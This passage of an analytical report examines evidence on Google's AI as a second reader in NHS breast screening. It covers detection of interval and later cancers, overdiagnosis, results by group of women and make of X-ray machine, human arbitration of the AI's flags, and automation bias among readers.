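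Transpara had marked the right place in 93 of the 120. In 13 of the 93, the radiologists saw an obvious abnormality on the original mammogram. In another 12, they saw a subtle sign that might or might not have justified a recall. The remaining 68 showed nothing abnormal, or only vague changes that would probably not have led to a recall. On this reading, 25 of the original 305 interval cancers, or 8%, were correctly marked and reasonably visible. Koch and colleagues calculate that the system could in theory prevent about 30% of interval cancers if every woman with the top score and a correct mark were recalled and diagnosed, but they doubt this would happen in practice.

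An earlier Swedish study had similar results. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) used an older version of the same software to re-examine the mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Koch and colleagues report that the software gave 33% of them the top score. In 19% of the 429 cases, it had marked the right place and radiologists could see at least a minimal sign. The Norwegian figure would be 18% if vague changes were also counted.

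A smaller review of three-dimensional mammograms, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, found that an AI marked the correct place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. Radiologists judged that 19 of the 46 showed no sign at screening.

A network may, however, pick up real signs that are too faint for people to see. In 37 of the Norwegian cases, the software marked the correct place on mammograms that the radiologists judged normal, which is hard to attribute entirely to luck. In the Danish study, software that flagged only 2.3% of healthy women flagged 21% of women with interval cancers. The software seems able to detect faint signs, but they help a patient only if someone agrees to recall her and the clinic can then find the tumour with other tests. On present evidence, a quarter is therefore closer to an upper limit for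 Google's system at the thresholds used than to the share of interval cancers that the NHS could expect to prevent.

### Whether the extra cancers matter

Finding more cancers is useful if those cancers would otherwise have done harm. Kelly and colleagues divided the cancers into a higher-risk and a lower-risk group. The higher-risk group contained all invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue, and high-grade cancers *in situ*, which have very abnormal-looking cells but are still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. The lower-risk group contained low- and intermediate-grade cancers *in situ*.

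The AI flagged 55% of the higher-risk cancers and the first reader flagged 44%, a difference of 10.9 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 13.5). For the lower-risk group, the AI flagged 53% and the first reader 47%, but the confidence interval for the difference (−2.1 to 12.5) included zero. For invasive cancers alone, the AI flagged 54%, compared with 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the final NHS decision.

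The team also simulated pairing the AI with the first reader and compared that pair's decisions, before arbitration, with those of the original two readers. The simulated pair flagged 231 cancers that the original readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had flagged. Of the 231 cancers, 215 (93%) were in the higher-risk group, as were 35 of the 40 (88%).

This is good evidence against the worry that the AI mainly finds trivial disease. But the higher-risk group is very broad, including both small, slow-growing invasive tumours and aggressive ones. For cancers found later, the records describe the tumour at diagnosis, up to three years after the mammogram the AI read. A lesion listed as invasive and 25 millimetres across may have been much smaller, or still in situ, when the AI flagged it. The AI's lead was largest for lesions of 20 to 30 millimetres, which may be partly because they had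 time to grow before diagnosis.

The benefit of an earlier diagnosis probably differs between the two kinds of later cancer. The reader study reports the grade of invasive tumours at the two London centres, from 1 (cells that look fairly normal and usually grow slowly) to 3 (very abnormal cells). Of the tumours with a recorded grade, 29 of 84 interval cancers and 36 of 180 next-round cancers were grade 3. Next-round cancers were also still causing no symptoms when the NHS found them. Finding them three years sooner might allow simpler treatment for some women and make little difference to others. Next-round cancers make up more than two-thirds of the later cancers that the AI flagged, but have had much less publicity than interval cancers. The AI marked the correct breast in 85.7% of the flagged next-round cancers and the exact lesion in 53.1%.

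#### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have been found without screening. Screen-detected and next-round cancers can be overdiagnosed, but an interval cancer found because it caused symptoms cannot, by definition.

*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) estimated how common overdiagnosis is in England. It compared the screening histories of 57,493 women with breast cancer and 105,653 similar women without it, and calculated how many cancers would be diagnosed by age 77 in women who attended every screen and in women who attended none. Screening brings many diagnoses forward, so the excess in screened women first rises and then shrinks after the last invitation, and the excess that remains at 77 is the estimate of overdiagnosis.

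Their central estimate of overdiagnosis was 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or just under three women in every 1,000 who attend throughout the programme. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.8% to 17.4%. Women who accept screening seem to have a slightly higher rate of breast cancer to begin with, and without a correction for this the estimate rises to 9.5%. An independent UK review had earlier used data from randomised trials to estimate overdiagnosis at 11% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening.

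If the same 3.7% applied to the 1.8 extra cancers that the AI flagged per 1,000 women, about seven more women would be overdiagnosed for every 100,000 screened, or about 31 at the top of the confidence interval. These figures are illustrative, because the extra cancers may differ from the average. A more sensitive reader may find a larger share of very slow tumours. The high proportion of invasive disease among the AI's extra detections suggests the opposite, though slow-growing invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too.

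The AIMS data cannot show how much overdiagnosis the AI might cause. The records count only cancers diagnosed within 39 months. If the AI flagged a harmless tumour that nobody diagnosed in that time, the study counted the flag as a false alarm. In real use, the clinic might biopsy and treat the same tumour. Counting such flags as false alarms could also make the AI look somewhat worse at telling healthy women from ill ones than it is.

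### What past records cannot show

Most of the uncertainty arises because, in 2016, women went to the clinic for further tests only if NHS staff recalled them. If only the AI would have recalled a woman, nobody took more images or a biopsy, and the researchers had to wait for any cancer to appear by itself. Follow-up of 39 months reduces this problem a good deal but does not remove it.

The bias can favour either the human readers or the AI. When a first reader flagged a cancer, the clinic was likely to confirm it, and at four of the five services the second reader could see that flag and may have been more inclined to agree. A correct flag from the AI alone could not be confirmed this way and counted only if the cancer was diagnosed within the follow-up period, which favours the human readers. But when a cancer was diagnosed later, the earlier flag counted as fully correct, whether or not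 the clinic could have found anything in 2016. The same rule applied to people, but the AI flagged far more of these cancers and so benefited more.

Adding more interval cancers to the sample lowers the human score more than the AI's, because the NHS's final decision had, by definition, missed all of them. The team had good reason to add them, since leaving them out would have hidden real screening failures, and the final rate of 2.9 per 1,000 women is close to what the team expected. They also make little difference to the main result. Without any interval cancers, the AI would have flagged about 998 of the remaining 1,665 cancers, or 60%. The first reader could have flagged at most 874, or 52%, even if none of that reader's correct flags had been on an interval cancer.

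Replacing women who had no later mammogram made the "cancer-free" label more reliable, but it also skewed the sample towards women who attend screening regularly. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed some women who could not keep up with screening for social or economic reasons. The results are therefore most reliable for women who attend regularly.

The best way to find out whether a woman flagged only by AI has cancer is to follow up the flag at the time. A Scottish study published on the same day as the AIMS papers, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), did this with Mia, another company's AI. It used Mia alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women at NHS Grampian. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared. Staff looked at these mammograms again, recalled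 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 1,000 women screened. Seven were invasive, three high-grade in situ and one intermediate-grade in situ.

The Scottish result confirms that an AI can lead to the diagnosis of cancers in women whom two people would not have recalled, and that most of these cancers can be of the more serious kind. It also shows how much a diagnosis depends on human judgement after the AI flags a mammogram. The reviewers dismissed 96% of the flags, in more than half of these cases because earlier mammograms showed that the area had not noticeably changed. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration in the normal process, so at least one person had been suspicious before Mia's output was available. Some of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall may have had cancers that Mia had correctly marked. The researchers plan to monitor interval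 cancers in the group, but the three years of follow-up were not complete when they published.

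## Results by group of women and make of X-ray machine

An AI system that reads mammograms better than people do on average can still read them worse for some women. Both AIMS papers therefore compare the AI with human readers by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density and make of X-ray machine. Neither found a systematic disadvantage for any group, but most groups were too small to reveal a moderate one.

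### What the comparisons tested

In the study of past records, Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the AI and the first reader across the groups. The AI's advantage in sensitivity was clearest in women over 65. Its specificity was within five percentage points of the first reader's in every group except women at their first screen and women aged 50 to 54, where it was significantly higher. These two groups largely overlap, because women are first invited between the ages of 50 and 53. Warren and colleagues found similar results after arbitration.

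The deprivation groups come from an official index that ranks English neighbourhoods and divides them into tenths, so they describe the area where a woman lives, not her own income. Breast density is the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue in the breast. This tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. The software that measured density worked only on Hologic images, so the density results exclude women screened on other machines.

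The main test in each group was whether the AI did at least as well as people. An AI could pass in every group and still find 60% of cancers in one and 45% in another, if human readers had a similar gap. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) defend this standard in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*. They argue that density and other physical differences affect how visible cancers are, so equal results may be impossible, and the fair requirement is that AI should not make any group worse off than it is now. The standard is lenient in one respect, because Google's system was ten percentage points more sensitive than the first reader overall and could lose most of that lead in one group and still pass.

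Kelly and colleagues also checked whether a given score meant a similar risk of cancer in different groups. They found no worrying differences at the thresholds in use. At higher thresholds, the AI flagged somewhat too many Asian women and women aged 50 to 59 compared with other women. That could matter if a service raised its threshold to reduce false alarms.

### The two groups that missed the margin

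In the larger study, the AI failed the non-inferiority test on sensitivity for two groups: women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods and women of mixed ethnicity.

In the most deprived tenth, the AI did better than the first reader by 7.0 points, but it failed the test because the confidence interval ran from −10.3 to 24.4 and the lower end had to stay above −5. Kelly and colleagues put the result down to chance, since the neighbouring tenths showed no such pattern. The group's size is more worrying than its result, because it had only 2,192 women, or 1.9% of the sample, although it represents a tenth of England's neighbourhoods.

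The 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers among them. The AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's (confidence interval −16.0 to 0), a difference of one cancer. The AI and the first reader agreed on nearly all the others.

Neither failure is evidence that the AI harms these women, because the study compared many groups without statistically correcting for the number of comparisons. A few odd results were likely even if the AI performed the same in every group.

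### How many cancers a fair comparison needs

A hypothetical group with 20 cancers shows the difficulty. The AI and the first reader each flag 10 of the cancers, including 7 that both flag. Both have a sensitivity of 50%, but with so few cancers, each confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The difference between the two sensitivities is zero, plus or minus 24 percentage points. Detecting one more or one fewer cancer would change either sensitivity by five percentage points, which is as large as the entire margin.

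Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cancers, so halving it takes four times as many cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group needs roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to narrow the confidence interval to five percentage points either way. Fewer might be enough if the AI performed much better than human readers.

The estimated number of examinations looks too low. In the study's sample, 7.6 women per 1,000 had a screen-detected cancer, so finding 150 to 200 such cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 women. The lower figure fits better if cancers found later also count. The results for the most deprived tenth of women also suggest that more women are needed. Their confidence interval was about 17 percentage points either way, and narrowing that to five would take 12 times as many women, or about 26,000.

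The reader study had 45,602 women after exclusions. If every ethnic group had the average rate of screen-detected cancer, the numbers would be roughly these:

| Recorded ethnicity | Women | Screen-detected cancers expected |
|---|---|---|
| White | 29,043 | 224 |
| Asian | 6,264 | 48 |
| Black | 4,104 | 32 |
| Other | 1,629 | 13 |
| Mixed | 1,106 | 9 |
| Not specified | 3,456 | 27 |

Only white women reach the target, even though the ethnic categories are broad. Warren and colleagues would have preferred finer categories but had too few women. Across all their comparisons by age, ethnicity, machine and so on, 25 of 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers of any kind. They call the analysis exploratory and recommend data sets with extra cases from smaller groups, because a representative sample will always have too few of these cases.

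Xi and Golden, writing for Google, reported "no notable systematic demographic disparities". This accurately describes what the researchers observed, but it does not prove that the AI works equally well for everyone.

### Siemens, GE and Hologic machines

In the reader study, sensitivity for the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines at the second London centre was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI as second reader than with two human readers (confidence interval −14.3 to 0), a difference of two cancers. On Hologic images, the AI workflow did better than the human one. The weaker result on Siemens images may be because Siemens machines supplied only 0.9% of the AI's training images, although they make up 16% of the machines in NHS screening.

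The two papers disagree somewhat about how the AI performed on Siemens images before arbitration. Warren and colleagues say its weakness on these images had already appeared in the larger study. Kelly and colleagues, who had much more data, describe performance as essentially consistent across the three makes. Service 3, which used only Siemens machines, contributed 23,400 women with 396 cancers, and the AI still performed well overall there.

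The threshold may explain part of the difference. Google chose service 3's threshold using that service's own past cases. At the second London centre, a single threshold covered a mix of machines that was 88% Hologic. That threshold may therefore have suited Siemens images less well, but two cancers are too few to tell.

AI software that uses one threshold for all X-ray machines can perform very differently from one model to another. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's own software, which is separate from Google's, on 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the software flagged 23.5% of women screened on the Siemens model and 5.0% of those screened on the Philips model. It missed 2 of the 62 screen-detected cancers on Siemens images and 12 of the 33 on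 Philips images.

Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of women flagged by almost a third, from 18.6% to 12.7%. On the Philips machine the software still missed 8 of the 33 cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for AI altogether. According to iCAD, the software was trained mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. Philips images were therefore a small part of its training data, as Siemens images were for Google's system.

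For the NHS, the bigger gap in the evidence is on GE machines. GE is the second most common make, but the reader study included only 271 women screened on its machines, perhaps four of whom had cancer, and gives no separate result for them. In the larger study, 7% of the sample came from GE machines, nearly all of it from one service. Results for one make also may not apply to all its models, since the AI recalled far more women on a newer Hologic machine than on an older one.

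### Women and records left out

Women whose images the AI cannot process, such as those with breast implants, would still have two human readers, so the AI would not directly help or harm them.

The AI would also read mammograms from other women with altered breasts. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an American study of 24,427 screens, examined a commercial system in women who had had breast surgery or had clips (small markers left in the breast after a biopsy). Sensitivity was at least 90% in every group, but the false positive rate roughly doubled. The study suggests that comparing images with earlier ones could help, but Google's system cannot do this. Warren and colleagues did not compare results for women with and without previous breast surgery.

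The team replaced women who had no later screen without matching the replacements on ethnicity or deprivation, which may also have skewed the groups. If women from poorer areas return less often, this will have made an already small group smaller. The most deprived tenth made up only 1.9% of the sample, though the choice of services probably contributed more to this than the replacements did.

Missing ethnicity records are a further problem. The 3,456 women in the reader study with no stated ethnicity had 83 cancers, or 24 per 1,000, compared with 15 per 1,000 among the rest, so they were not a random sample of the women in the study. Sensitivity in this group was 6.0 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers (confidence interval −12.7 to 0.6), a difference of five cancers. The records don't show whether these women belonged mainly to one ethnic group.

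Ethnicity records outside London may be much worse. The larger study included 1,132 women recorded as being of mixed ethnicity across all five services, and the reader study included 1,106 at its two London centres. These are very probably the same women, which would leave only about 26 among the roughly 70,000 women at the other three services. That is implausibly few for an area that includes Leicester, and the most likely explanation is that those services seldom recorded ethnicity. If so, the larger study's ethnic comparisons are in effect limited to women in London.

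Kelly and colleagues call for the NHS to collect ethnicity data more reliably, because otherwise no one could monitor fairness once an AI was in use. Two months of live data from two services were not enough to judge fairness.

### Ethnicity in studies of other systems

Oberije and colleagues studied 306,839 past screens from North London, Devon and Gateshead using a system from DeepHealth, which now owns iCAD. Some of the researchers worked for the developer. Their ethnicity data was also incomplete, since only the North London centre had usable data and 17% of its records lacked it. When the AI acted as second reader, the simulated detection rate fell slightly, from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000 for white women and from 8.0 to 7.9 for all other women combined.

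This is reassuring, but the study's design made a large gap between groups unlikely. Whenever the AI disagreed with the first reader, a human second reader took over, so the AI could cause a cancer to be missed only by agreeing when the first reader wrongly gave the all-clear. Combining Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity women into one group could also hide differences between them.

DeepHealth staff also led the largest American study. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 examinations from before 109 sites began using the company's AI with 208,891 from afterwards. A single radiologist read each examination, and a specialist reviewed those the radiologist had cleared but the AI had flagged as suspicious. Cancer detection rose by 20.4% in Black women and by 21.8% in both Hispanic and white women. The increase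 in recalls varied more between the groups.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Extra cancers found | Extra recalls | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.91 | 5.9 | about 6 |
| Hispanic women | 0.73 | 9.9 | about 14 |
| White women | 1.23 | 4.8 | about 4 |

So Hispanic women had a similar percentage gain in detection, but it took many more recalls to achieve. This is partly because breast cancer is less common among them. It may also be partly chance, because Louis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the AI's effect between ethnic groups. The word "equitable" in the title describes the detection rates better than the recalls.

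The strongest comparison of Black and white women comes from Emory University in Atlanta. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit's software for three-dimensional mammograms on 163,449 examinations. Some of the authors were Lunit employees. There were 653 screen-detected cancers in Black women and 619 in white women, well above the number that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Performance did not differ significantly by race, even though only 4% of the patients in the training data were Black. The results for Asian and Hispanic women are much less certain because there were only 61 cancers in Asian women and 27 in Hispanic women.

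*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), another analysis of Emory's images, found that a different model's positive results were less often correct for Black patients. Most of these patients' mammograms came from one type of scanner, so the scanner could be the cause.

### Breast density

The evidence that performance varies with breast density is stronger than the evidence that it varies with ethnicity. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports a 2026 study by Marthe Larsen and colleagues, who ran Transpara on 200,000 Norwegian examinations. The area under the curve fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only screen-detected cancers. Interval cancers seem to account for much of the decline,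 as they were six times as common in the densest group as in the least dense. In the Emory study, which left interval cancers out of its performance scores, Lunit's software was only slightly weaker in dense breasts. *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found that performance differed significantly with density.

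Dense tissue also hides cancers from human readers, so an AI that does worse in dense breasts may still help find them. In the American study by Louis and colleagues, detection rose by 22.7% in women with dense breasts and 21.0% in the others. Oberije and colleagues found that the AI flagged 46.8% of the interval cancers in women with denser breasts, compared with 41.2% overall. Some of those cancers may have been flagged by chance, if the system also flags healthy women more often when they have dense breasts.

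## The reader study of arbitration with the AI

The comparison with past decisions left the AI's flags unreviewed. Warren and colleagues had NHS readers arbitrate them.

### How the study worked

The study included 45,602 women, 723 of whom had cancer, and each woman was in both arms. The human arm used the two original readers' recorded decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall.

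These rules produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The total of 8,732 counts a woman twice if she qualified in both arms. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers from the two centres arbitrated in pairs. They had 13.5 years' experience on average, but only one had used AI before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases from another centre, each showing the AI's result and whether the woman had cancer.

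Each pair looked at the mammograms, including any from the previous round, before seeing the earlier opinions. In the human arm, these were the two readers' comments and sketches, which research radiographers had copied by hand to hide the original outcome. In the AI arm, the pair saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes at the same time. Each pair then agreed on a decision and drew a box around any area they wanted the clinic to investigate.

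Warren and colleagues' arbitrators saw the AI's output and responded to it, whereas earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, replaced the second reader with Lunit's software in the same Danish screens that Kühl and colleagues had used. When the software disagreed with the first reader about a woman whose case had never gone to arbitration, the researchers simulated a verdict, set to be right about as often as the real arbitrators' verdicts. This assumes that people judge a flag from software as accurately as one from a colleague, and Elhakim and colleagues acknowledged that the effect in real life was unknown. Other researchers had reused the second reader's old decision as the verdict, which may make the AI workflow look more like the human one than it is.

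The arbitrators worked outside live care and their normal hours, their decisions affected no patients, and they always knew which cases involved the AI. People can read mammograms differently under such conditions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), study radiologists flagged 59% of a set of examinations, compared with 34% flagged by the original screening radiologists. Half of the women in that set had cancer, which may have made the study radiologists more likely to suspect it.

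Warren and colleagues kept the natural mix of cases, so 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. In the human arm, their arbitrators recalled 4.3% of women at centre 1 and 4.1% at centre 2, compared with the NHS's 4.9% and 4.4% at what are very probably the same two services. They also cleared about 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the NHS had found through the original visit. Because the same people arbitrated both arms under the same conditions, the comparison between the arms is more reliable than the absolute figures for either.

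Neither arm measures how using AI as the second reader might change the first readers' decisions. The first readers made their decisions years earlier, expecting a colleague to read the images after them. They might become more careful, or less so, if they knew that software would be the only other reader.

### The result after arbitration

| | Two human readers | First reader and AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
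|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% | 1.2 points (−0.7 to 3.2) |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% | 0.3 points (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% | −0.3 points (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 18.0% | 20.0% | 1.9 points (1.0 to 2.9) |

The AI arm met the five-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. It detected 356 of the 723 cancers, compared with 347 without the AI. The confidence interval for this difference of nine ranges from about five fewer to 23 more. The AI arm would also have recalled roughly 140 fewer women without cancer, although the difference in the overall recall rate was not statistically significant. A separate measure, which counts a detection only if the arbitrators' box was in the right place, also showed no significant difference (71.4 with the AI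 and 70.5 without).

Most of the improvement came from centre 1, which accounted for seven of the nine extra cancers. Its recall rate fell significantly, from 4.3% to 3.7%. At centre 2, the recall rates were 4.1% and 4.2%.

The arbitration rules probably explain much of the fall in recalls. The published figures imply that at centre 1 about 750 women went to the clinic without arbitration in the human arm but only about 360 in the AI arm, because the AI agreed with the first reader less often than the human second reader had. Arbitrators therefore reviewed several hundred recalls that would otherwise have gone ahead without arbitration. If that is why recalls fell, centre 1 could get some of the benefit without AI by arbitrating recalls that both readers agree on, as centre 2 already does.

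### Where the extra detections went

The counts below are calculated from Warren and colleagues' percentages. "Before" means that at least one of the two readers, human or AI, had flagged the woman.

| Cancers | Total | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
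| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The share of interval cancers flagged by the AI arm fell from 32.4% before arbitration to 8.8% afterwards, and the human arm's share fell from 15.4% to 5.9%. For next-round cancers, the AI arm's share fell from 34.0% to 8.1% and the human arm's from 12.8% to 5.5%. In total, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (17% more), but only nine more afterwards (less than 3% more). Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with the AI did not lead to earlier detection once people had arbitrated.

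This changes the meaning of a prominent figure in the larger study. Kelly and colleagues projected that using the AI as second reader would raise the cancer detection rate by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every proposed recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. Both figures describe detection before arbitration, because past records could show only which cancers would reach the arbitrators or the clinic. They explain this in their methods section but give the 17.7% in the abstract without the qualification. At the two London centres, detection rose by almost the same amount before arbitration, 17%, but very little of that increase remained afterwards.

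Arbitration reduced the number of women wrongly flagged, as the NHS intends it to, from about 5,300 to 1,400 in the AI arm and from about 3,900 to 1,600 in the human arm. The AI arm therefore had many more false alarms than the human arm before arbitration, but slightly fewer afterwards.

### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrators cleared 93 women who had cancer and whom the AI had flagged: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. Xi and Golden describe these as correct recall decisions that the arbitrators mistakenly overruled. But the arbitrators had to judge the area the AI had marked, and Warren and colleagues found that it was often the wrong one.

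| Position of the AI's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| True location not recorded | 9 |

So the arbitrators were right to see nothing suspicious in the box for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was known. Following the AI might still have helped some of them, though partly by luck, because a clinic examines more than one spot. The clearest missed opportunities were the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer.

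The larger study also found this weakness beyond the overruled cases. The AI marked the exact location of little more than half of the interval and next-round cancers it flagged.

Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced many of the decisions. About 70 of the 93 women (75%) had earlier images, compared with around half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. The arbitrators said the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of those 70 cases (65.7% in the paper's results, 71% in its discussion). Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change since the last screen, or may have discounted the AI because they knew it had not compared the new images with the earlier ones. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, but some cancers grow too slowly to show a change in that time.

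False boxes may also have made the arbitrators less inclined to trust the AI. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. This overlaps with the problem of boxes that missed the cancer, since those also count as false boxes, and 36 of the women had only boxes of that kind.

The arbitrators had to find these cancers among many more false alarms. They reviewed 3,124 AI flags on women without cancer and correctly dismissed 2,307, or 74%. Altogether they overruled the AI for 2,400 women, about one in 26 of whom had cancer, compared with one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm. If the arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 flags, they would have recalled up to 93 more women with cancer, but the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%.

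### Whether the arbitrators distrusted the AI

After the study, 21 of the 22 arbitrators answered a survey. One did not trust the AI's information at all, 15 somewhat trusted it, four moderately trusted it, one trusted it very much and none trusted it "extremely", the top of the scale. Asked when the AI was unreliable, 12 said it flagged too many calcium specks and 12 mentioned women with earlier images. Six gave both answers, so 18 gave at least one.

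They were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 48% of the AI-arm cases they arbitrated, and in 87% of the 93 cancer cases where they overruled it. The second figure is mostly to be expected, since overruling the AI means disagreeing with it. It does not show whether they already distrusted the software or disagreed because of how the images looked.

Comparing how the arbitrators treated AI flags and human flags is more useful. The published counts can be used to calculate how often they dismissed each kind of flag on interval and next-round cancers.

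| Flags on interval and next-round cancers | Flagged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| By the AI, with or without the first reader | 105 | 80 (76%) |
| By the first reader but not the AI | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| By either reader in the human arm | 51 | 30 (59%) |

The arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags most often, but they also dismissed most of the human ones. Probably these cancers were hard to see whoever had flagged them, and the AI's misplaced boxes led to somewhat more dismissals. If distrust of software were the main cause, the gap between the AI's dismissal rate and the human readers' should be much wider.

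The number of arbitrations rose because the AI flagged more women than the human second readers had, and its decisions matched the first reader's less often. Manthorpe, in the Sky News report, blamed distrust for this increase as well, but distrust cannot have caused it, because the rules determined which cases went to arbitration before any arbitrator had seen the AI's output.

Live screening in Sweden provides stronger evidence of distrust. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis that Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in March 2025. They ran Lunit's software alongside two radiologists for 54,991 women, and a panel of radiologists discussed every woman whom any of the three had flagged.

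| Who flagged the woman | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, but the women they recalled after an AI flag were far more likely to have cancer. About ten in every 1,000 AI flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about five in every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist. The panels seem to have required much more convincing signs of cancer before recalling a woman flagged by the AI.

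However, a panel that recalls only the most suspicious 5% of a group will naturally find cancer in a high share of them, and recalling the next 10% might have found few more cancers. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to count the interval cancers among the women the panels cleared, which should help show whether the panels were right to clear them.

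Panels elsewhere have accepted more of the AI's flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a German study that used Transpara as an extra reader for 15,356 women and let the panel see its output. Subtracting the results for human double reading leaves 861 women sent to the panel only because of the AI. The panel recalled about 149 of them (17%), and ten had cancer. Those ten made up nearly 9% of the 115 cancers found, so an AI can still add to detection when humans review its flags. But Transpara did not replace either of the two human readers, and all nine of the extra invasive cancers were of a type that usually grows slowly.

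The number of flags may matter too. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, another German study, the software warned radiologists when they judged an examination normal but the AI found it highly suspicious. Only 1.5% of examinations triggered this warning. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is nearly half, whereas the Swedish panels recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women flagged by AI alone. Accepting a warning did not always lead to a recall, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest that people take rare warnings more seriously.

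### When readers rely on AI too much

Greater trust in the AI would bring a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Several experiments have found this bias in people reading medical images.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten experienced NHS screening readers to read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. Readers were misled when the software marked nothing at the site of a cancer. For the 14 cancers it had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze settled on fewer points per second. They coped well with false alarms, and their median specificity for the 14 women the software had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%.

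The study was small, and the readers always used the AI in the second round, so part of the change could have come from reading the same cases again. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers also acknowledged that the readers had little experience with AI. But the drop in sensitivity was large, and the readers were the kind of people who would arbitrate in the NHS.

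Wrong advice can have an even larger effect when it includes a specific diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

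Experience fully protected readers from false AI alarms in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% but did not change the share for very experienced readers. Readers who interpret an image correctly may also fail to act on their interpretation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees who had put a breast image in the right category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

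In the AIMS workflow, the first reader never sees the AI's output, which removes one opportunity for this bias, but the arbitrators do. If the first reader has flagged a woman and the AI has not, the arbitrators get images without boxes, which may persuade them that nothing is wrong.

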